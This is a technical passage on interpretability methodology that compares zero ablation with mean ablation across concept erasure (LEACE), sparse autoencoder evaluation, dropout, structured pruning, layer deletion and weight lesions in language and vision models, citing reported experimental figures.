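The guarantee about linear classifiers doesn't depend on the mean term. Adding any constant vector after the projection shifts all class means equally, so they stay equal. As *Representation Surgery* (2024) points out, many different maps provide this protection, and one therefore has to choose among them by how much they change the vectors. If an edit $Px + b$ moves the overall average by $c = P\mu + b - \mu$, its mean squared change is

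$$\mathbb{E}\|P(X-\mu) - (X - \mu)\|^2 + \|c\|^2.$$

The second term is smallest when $c = 0$. This is the only reason LEACE subtracts the mean before projecting, and the edit leaves the average vector unchanged.

Whether the constant matters depends on what reads the edited vectors. A classifier trained on them can learn a new bias that absorbs any shift. One test in the LEACE paper erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then fitted a new classifier that predicted the person's profession with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before the edit. This kind of test can't distinguish zero from the mean. Omitting the mean, as the projection $x^\perp = Px$ in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does, therefore does no harm when researchers retrain whatever reads the vectors. The shift can matter for the later layers of a language model because they keep their old weights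 and thresholds.

### What nonlinear layers can still read

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear functions, and a transformer's MLPs are nonlinear. Suppose that after erasure a coordinate $c$ is 7 for every positive review, 6 for half of the negative ones and 8 for the other half. Both classes have a mean of 7, and no linear classifier can separate them. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 7) + \mathrm{ReLU}(7 - c)$ is 0 for every positive review and 1 for every negative one. The LEACE paper conjectures that, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, there is no practical way to prevent all nonlinear functions from recovering a concept without damaging the vectors.

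Newer methods try to remove more. *MANCE* (2026) can use LEACE as a first step before making nonlinear edits, and measures what remains with an MLP. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erased vectors with three kinds of nonlinear classifier. On biographies, the classifiers recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. They recovered profession with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy. On two other data sets, their accuracy in recovering the erased concept was at most about 7 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common label.

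### Erasing grammar with and without the mean

The LEACE paper also erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven language models. It compared LEACE with an older method, SAL, which projects the concept's directions to zero. The table gives the loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone.

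| Model | Intact | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

In all seven models, SAL made predictions worse than those based on the frequencies alone, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. LEACE did the same in three of the four Pythia models, so intervening at every layer can do harm even when it keeps the average.

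SAL has no bias term and doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. Either difference could have caused the extra damage, so the gap between the two methods doesn't isolate the mean's contribution.

The experimenters fitted LEACE one layer at a time, from first to last, on activations computed after the earlier layers had been edited. Editing one layer changes the distribution of activations that reaches the next, so a mean recorded in the intact model may no longer be accurate. The same problem arises when ablating a direction at many layers while trying to preserve the mean.

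A more recent comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), has the same limitation. It erases three kinds of grammatical information from BERT. Mean projection uses class means to find the directions and then sets the coordinates along them to zero, so it doesn't keep the mean, despite its name. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

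| Erased information | Intact | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 94.12% | 79.49% | 86.82% |
| Fine parts of speech (45 classes) | 94.12% | 65.39% | 70.96% |
| Coarse parts of speech (12 classes) | 94.12% | 86.87% | 90.18% |

LEACE did about half as much damage as mean projection for grammatical relations and coarse parts of speech, and about a fifth less for fine parts of speech. Linear classifiers could recover about equally little after either method (14.33% after both for grammatical relations), so more thorough erasure doesn't explain mean projection's extra damage. LEACE differs from mean projection in that it keeps the average activation and allows for correlations, and either difference could explain the gap.

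Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got the same result when they zeroed that many random coordinates. This agrees with the control experiment on massive activations, where zeroing a few median-sized coordinates did no harm.

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) reports an older experiment that changes only the constant. It describes each language by its mean vector and the directions in which its vectors vary most. Projecting text in one language onto another language's directions and mean greatly increased perplexity. When the projection used the other language's directions but the text's own mean, performance was similar to that with the text's own directions. In the deeper layers, the other language's mean therefore caused most of the increase in perplexity. This shows that later layers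 can depend heavily on the constant, although the experiment compares one language's mean with another's rather than with zero.

### Sparse features that are usually zero

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come closer to giving zero a natural meaning. An SAE describes an activation vector as a sum of features, only a few of them active at a time:

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $z_i$, which is usually zero or positive. The vector $b$ is the decoder bias, the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE misses.

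One common sparse autoencoder design keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to GPT-4. If 128 of 131,072 features are active at a time, the average feature is zero on 99.9% of inputs, so the later layers have often processed vectors without it. Replacing the feature's activation with its mean is a worse choice here because it would activate the feature slightly on every input. The same can be true for a ReLU neuron that is usually off.

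This argument fails for features that are almost always active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested whether these dense features are an accident of training. It removed the subspace they span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features had no comparable effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's own activations. Many of them form pairs that point in opposite directions.

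What a zero means also depends on the decoder bias. The two review classes, centred at 5 and 9, could have at least three descriptions, all equally accurate at the class centres:

- With a bias of 7 and a pair of opposite features, one feature adds 2 for positive reviews and the other subtracts 2 for negative ones. Zeroing the positive feature moves positive reviews to 7, the overall mean.
- If the bias is 5, a single feature can add 4 for positive reviews. Zeroing it moves them to 5, where they look like typical negative reviews.
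- With no bias, one feature is always active, at 5 or 9. Zeroing it moves all reviews to 0, as directional ablation does.

Setting every feature to zero therefore gives the bias $b$, plus the error if the experimenter keeps it, and not a zero vector.

The SAE's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ can also distort an ablation. If an experimenter zeroes a feature and passes the SAE's output on to the model, the ablation removes $\varepsilon$ along with the feature. Subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the original vector avoids this. The experimenter can also compare the result with a run that uses the SAE's reconstruction with no features zeroed.

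A feature can also be zero when its concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that seems to mark words beginning with S but doesn't always activate on them. On the word "short", a more specific feature carries the first-letter information. Ablating that specific feature had a strong effect, which disappeared once the experimenters removed the "starts with S" direction from it. Zeroing the general feature where it is already inactive changes nothing, even though the model still represents the first letter.

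### The loss-recovered score

Zero ablation also appears in the standard test of how well an SAE preserves a model's behaviour. The experimenter measures the model's loss three times: intact, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, and with zeros in its place. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

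A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an SAE that always outputs the zero vector would score 0%.

An SAE's score rises with the loss that zeroing causes. In a constructed example, replacing one layer's output with its SAE reconstruction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3. If zeroing the layer gives a loss of 12, the SAE scores $8.7/9 \approx 97\%$. If the experimenter instead uses the layer's mean output as the worst case, and this gives a loss of 5, the same SAE scores $1.7/2 = 85\%$. An SAE with no active features and a decoder bias equal to the mean would also give a loss of 5, so it would score 78% against zero even though its output carries no information about the text.

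Gao and colleagues argue that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even an SAE that explains the behaviour very poorly can get a high score. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% when they inserted it into GPT-4, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report this equivalent compute, which requires no ablated baseline.

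Researchers have continued to use zero as the baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, defines the score with this baseline, though it describes good results on sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) zeroes the activations at the layer under study, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the residual stream with the all-zero vector. *ProtSAE* (2025) measures the loss against a zero baseline, but measures the squared reconstruction error against always predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues also use the mean for squared error.

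Differences between SAEs can look negligible on this scale. In one set of results from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the score rises only from 0.979 to 0.997 as the average number of active features increases from 107 to 1,924. But the unrecovered part falls sevenfold, from 0.021 to 0.003.

The score can also be misleadingly low. When Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, only deleting the first substantially changed the loss. If zeroing a layer raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.05, an SAE with a loss of 3.02 recovers only 60%, although it does far less harm than the SAE that scored 97%.

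For an SAE trained on the whole residual stream, using the mean instead of zero as the baseline would solve only part of the problem. In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, zeroing the stream at every position makes all logits equal, so the loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 10.8 nats for 50,257 tokens. Inserting the mean everywhere could give a lower loss, but it also removes the entire text, so the model can hardly do better than predict tokens by their overall frequency, which is still a very low standard. In LLaMA 7B, predicting from token frequencies alone gives a loss of 2.90 bits per byte, compared with 0.69 for the intact model. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 0.79 would score about 95% even with token frequencies as the baseline, so a report of the score should also give the increase in loss.

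## Dropout, pruning and convolutional networks: where zero can be a fitting value

Zero is a fitting value for a feature that is nearly always off, because later layers usually receive zero for it. Similarly, in a direct comparison on convolutional image classifiers, replacing activations with zero did less damage than replacing them with their mean.

### Zero and the mean in an image classifier

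A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fixed more and more feature maps at constant values and measured how fast accuracy fell. They tried both zero and the map's mean over the training images, calculated separately for each place in the grid. Accuracy fell significantly less with zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

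Replacing an activation with zero deletes the same information as replacing it with the mean. By Li and Janson's argument against zero, the extra damage here must come from inserting the mean.

A likely reason is that these networks pass their feature maps through ReLU, so a map is 0 wherever its filter's pattern is absent. Suppose 20 maps are each off on 95% of images and at 10 on the rest, independently. All 20 are off on 36% of images, so setting them all to zero gives later layers the most common combination, while setting each to its mean of 0.5 gives them a combination that no image produces. Morcos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by checking whether the maps that are usually off account for the difference.

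Most of these networks also differ from transformers in using batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each feature map separately. After training, the shift and scale are fixed, so zeroing one map doesn't rescale the others, as it would with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization were much more robust to the removal of feature maps than networks without it.

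The result is therefore weak evidence about attention heads, which have no off state at zero. In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, zero ablation did more damage on average than mean ablation. MLP neurons with ReLU or GELU are more like the feature maps, so for them the feature-map result is a good reason not to assume that mean ablation is safer.

### What dropout shows a network

Training can also make zeros familiar. Dropout sets each unit to zero with some probability $p$ at every training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. It also multiplies the surviving units by $1/(1-p)$, so that the expected value of each unit stays the same:

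$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m\,a}{1-p}\right] = a,$$

where $a$ is the activation and $m$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise.

Zero ablation leaves out this rescaling. Suppose a later neuron adds up 100 units that always equal 1. With $p = 0.1$, dropout removes about ten of them and raises the others to 1.11, so the sum is still 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. If an experimenter zeroes ten units without rescaling, the sum is 90, three standard deviations below its average in training. Zeroing a single unit gives 99, well within the usual range. Dropout therefore prepares a network better for losing one unit than for losing a group whose average values add up to a large total.

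Dropout prepares a network even less for losing a whole attention head. If dropout zeroed each of a head's 64 channels independently with probability 10%, it would zero all 64 at once with probability $10^{-64}$.

Some training methods remove whole layers. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers of a residual network, leaving the residual stream unchanged at those layers. LayerDrop applies the same idea to transformers, partly so that users can later delete layers from the trained model. After this training, the remaining layers have often processed a stream without one layer's output. Zeroing a single head still creates a condition that did not occur in training, because training removed that head only together with the rest of its layer.

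Morcos and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, then zeroed more and more units to test how far dropout protected the networks. Training accuracy hardly fell until the share of zeroed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had learned randomly assigned labels lost accuracy much faster than networks that had learned the true ones. With true labels, the dropout rate made little difference to how well the networks withstood ablation. All the networks had some dropout, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their tolerance came from it.

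Tolerance also doesn't mean that later layers treat a zero as missing information. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the same information into several units. Zeroing one copy then does little harm, even if the intact network uses that copy. The same problem arises in Chan and colleagues' example of a model that switches to a backup module.

A network can also compensate for a missing part without having been trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. When they ablated attention layer 18 on a factual prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token's logit, which offset part of the ablation's effect. They ablated by resampling, so the result doesn't show that this model would handle zeros well. Many developers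 of large language models leave dropout out of pre-training, and for those models a researcher can't justify zero ablation by arguing that dropout exposed the model to zeros.

### When the part really is deleted

Pruning makes a network smaller and faster by deleting parts of it. Zero ablation shows what happens if an engineer deletes a neuron and changes nothing else.

But the engineer can also keep the neuron's average, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did when they shrank GPT-2 small. If neuron $j$ has the mean activation $\mu_j$ and the output vector $w_j$, and $P$ is the set of deleted neurons, the layer's output bias changes from $b$ to

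$$b' = b + \sum_{j \in P} \mu_j w_j.$$

The smaller network then computes exactly what the original would compute with those neurons fixed at their means. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, calls this step bias propagation and uses it to define a dead unit as one that can be replaced with its mean while barely increasing the loss. Nanda's head that always writes 100 would count as dead by this definition.

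Comparing plain deletion with bias propagation compares zero ablation with mean ablation for the whole deleted set. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) made this comparison in DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, after deleting the half of its MLP neurons whose activations varied least. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLAP, a similar method for language models. FLAP scores each channel by its variance multiplied by the squared length of its output weights, deletes the channels with low scores, and adds a bias to replace their means. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested FLAP and its own method, CanICA, with and without this bias on two chat models.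 CanICA keeps neurons that tend to be active together.

| Model and method | Intact | Plain deletion | Means kept | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, 50% of MLP neurons (accuracy) | 81.73% | 26.04% | 66.40% | 72% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, 20%, FLAP (perplexity) | 11.60 | 18.28 | 17.09 | 15% |
| Vicuna-7B, 20%, FLAP (perplexity) | 11.32 | 16.69 | 16.27 | 7% |
| Vicuna-7B, 20%, CanICA (perplexity) | 11.32 | 16.37 | 15.85 | 9% |

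The last column shows how much of the damage from plain deletion disappears when the means are kept as constants. For the language models, it compares losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. Keeping the means recovered almost three quarters of the lost accuracy in DeiT-Base, but most of the damage to the language models remained. FLAP's bias raised accuracy on five of six question-answering and reasoning tests for each language model and slightly lowered it on the sixth.

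The mean isn't always the best constant, so the best constant could undo at least as much of the damage as the language-model figures show. Those figures also depend on which parts the engineer deletes. Neurons that hardly vary carry little information, so most of the damage from deleting them is likely to come from losing their average. This makes the DeiT result a favourable case for the mean, but the choice of neurons doesn't explain all of it. When Berisha and colleagues dropped the variance criterion but kept the means, accuracy was 55.19%, more than twice the accuracy when low-variance neurons were deleted without keeping their means.

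FLAP also prefers to delete channels that vary little, but its bias makes a much smaller difference. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues deleted only 20% of the parameters. An and colleagues report that the benefit of the bias in LLaMA-7B grows as they delete more of the model, as we would expect if many small averages add up. The type of neuron may also matter. Llama models multiply the output of the nonlinear function by a second linear function of the input, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, and its average may be close to zero. Liu and colleagues didn't report the averages, so we can't check this from their results.

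### When the mean is the best constant

DeiT-Base and Morcos and colleagues' networks both classify images, but the mean did far better than zero in DeiT-Base and worse than zero in the convolutional networks. A second-order approximation of the loss shows how both results are possible. Let $a_s$ be a unit's activation on input $s$, $g_s$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and $h_s$ the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Replacing the activation with a constant $c$ on all $n$ inputs changes the average loss by roughly

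$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \left[g_s (c - a_s) + \tfrac{1}{2} h_s (c - a_s)^2\right].$$

If the curvatures are positive, the best constant is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

The optimal replacement value is the ordinary mean when the gradients average to zero and the curvature is the same on every input. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that replacing an activation with its mean is optimal under conditions like these, and notes that the gradients on individual inputs are often small in well-trained networks.

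When the curvature varies, the best constant is a weighted mean that gives more weight to inputs where the loss is more sensitive to the unit. The neuron that outputs 0 on 95% of inputs and 10 on the rest has an ordinary mean of 0.5. If the gradients average to zero and the loss is 20 times more sensitive when the neuron is off, the best constant is about 0.03, which is practically zero. Under the same gradient condition, a neuron that always stays between 2.9 and 3.1 has a best constant in that range, whatever the curvatures are.

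The DeiT experiment deliberately selected neurons of the second kind. Morcos and colleagues removed feature maps in random order, which would have included many maps of the first kind. This difference could explain the opposite results. However, the two networks also differ in architecture and normalization, and the approximation is only reliable for small changes.

### Further training makes the constant less important

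Berisha and colleagues trained the pruned versions of DeiT-Base for ten more epochs, or passes through the training images. Accuracy rose to 80.99% in the version that kept the means and 80.62% in the one that didn't, shrinking the gap from 40 percentage points to 0.37. The remaining weights can evidently learn to make up for a missing constant, much as a classifier trained on shifted vectors can learn a new bias.

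For language models, researchers disagree about whether restoring the means is enough. An and colleagues argue that doing so can largely replace retraining. With half of LLaMA-7B deleted, their method reached a perplexity of 31.80, while a competing method reached 38.12 after further training. But the two methods delete different parts of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restoring the means.

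Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, object that a fixed bias captures only the average and that quality still falls substantially when FLAP deletes much of the model. Instead of the bias, they train small extra matrices in the attention layers, whose corrections can depend on the input. They report better perplexity and accuracy than FLAP at every pruning ratio they tested, but they also use a different method to choose what to delete. If an input-dependent correction outperforms the best constant on the same deleted parts, some of the damage must come from lost information.

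A pruned model may perform well after further training because zero was harmless from the start or because training repaired the damage. Its performance is therefore weak evidence of how the later layers of the original model respond to zero.

### Skipping whole layers

Deleting a whole transformer layer sets its update to the residual stream to zero. Deleting one layer often does little harm, as in Belrose and colleagues' test on Pythia-6.9B, but deleting several at once does much more harm.

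*PCC* (2026) starts from ShortGPT, which deletes the layers with the least influence on the stream. In LLaMA3-8B, this raised perplexity from 6.13 to 57.77. Learning a linear correction for 0.5% of the stream's channels lowered it to 27.74, which undoes about a third of the increase in loss. Rescaling the same share of channels lowered it to 33.53, which undoes about a quarter. A small part of the stream therefore accounts for much of the damage. But both corrections depend on the current input, so they don't show how much a constant alone would repair.

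Liu and colleagues' comparison includes Shortened LLaMA, a method that deletes whole layers, applied here without correction or further training. At 20% pruning, it raised Vicuna-7B's perplexity from 11.32 to 25.87, compared with 16.69 for FLAP without its bias. The average scores on the six tests were much closer, falling from 59.2% to 52.0% with layer deletion and to 52.8% with FLAP. A task score can therefore make layer deletion look almost as harmless as a more selective method, even when the model predicts ordinary text much worse.

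Whether a layer's attention or MLP part is more expendable also depends on how much of the model has already been removed. Kara laouar and colleagues describe earlier work that removed attention and MLP parts separately. Removing attention parts did less harm until about 17% of the model was gone, after which removing MLP parts did less. A score from zeroing one part in an otherwise intact model may therefore not predict the effect of deleting it together with many others.

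### Zeroing weights instead of activations

Researchers can also zero weights, the learned numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs. A weight of zero means no connection, and the average weight in most matrices is close to zero because positive and negative weights usually balance. This does not make zero a typical activation. Suppose a neuron's two inputs are always 10 and 2, and their weights are 1 and −1. The average weight is 0, but the output is always 8. Replacing both weights with their mean changes the output to 0, as zeroing them does, whereas mean ablation of the activation would leave it at 8.

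Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five language models with about a billion parameters each and compared the resulting errors with the symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Each lesion zeroed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the weights in one matrix of one layer, or all of them. Lesions in attention matrices produced a somewhat different mixture of symptoms from lesions in MLP matrices.

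To check whether this difference depended on using zero, they repeated some of the lesions in a Gemma 3 model. They replaced the selected weights with the mean of the whole matrix, of each row or of each column, and compared the results with zeroing the same weights. The first column below gives the size of the inserted values relative to the weights they replaced. The second gives how much features of the generated text, such as its length, differed from those after zeroing. The third gives the typical factor by which the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions differed between mean replacement and zeroing.

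| Replacement | Relative size | Difference in text | Factor in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the matrix | 0.2% | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| Row means | 2.5% | 2.46 | 1.17 |
| Column means | 4.9% | 2.70 | 1.55 |

The mean of the matrix is so close to zero that inserting it is almost the same as inserting zero, so the typical size of the damage hardly changed. Row and column means are larger and changed the results more. The direction of the contrast between lesions to the key matrix and to MLP matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the zero-ablation result when the matrix mean was used, but only 0.38 with row means and 0.40 with column means.

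Even using the mean of the matrix changed the generated text by 1.37, more than the contrast of 1.16 between key and MLP lesions on the same scale. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early word and lead to a different continuation, so individual outputs are unreliable measures of a lesion's effect. Roll and colleagues average over many outputs, which reduces this problem.

The control shows that zero is a reasonable replacement for a randomly chosen weight, but not that the activations after the lesion are normal. In a model without biases, zeroing a whole value matrix makes each affected head output zero, just as ordinary zero ablation does. If a whole key matrix is zeroed instead, the heads still output an evenly weighted average of the value vectors.

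Partial lesions also differ from dropout. Roll and colleagues didn't enlarge the surviving weights, because they wanted to damage the model, not preserve its expected output. They treat the results as a controlled stress test, not as evidence of what a component normally does. Zero is a suitable value for such a test, as it is for an engineer who plans to delete the component.
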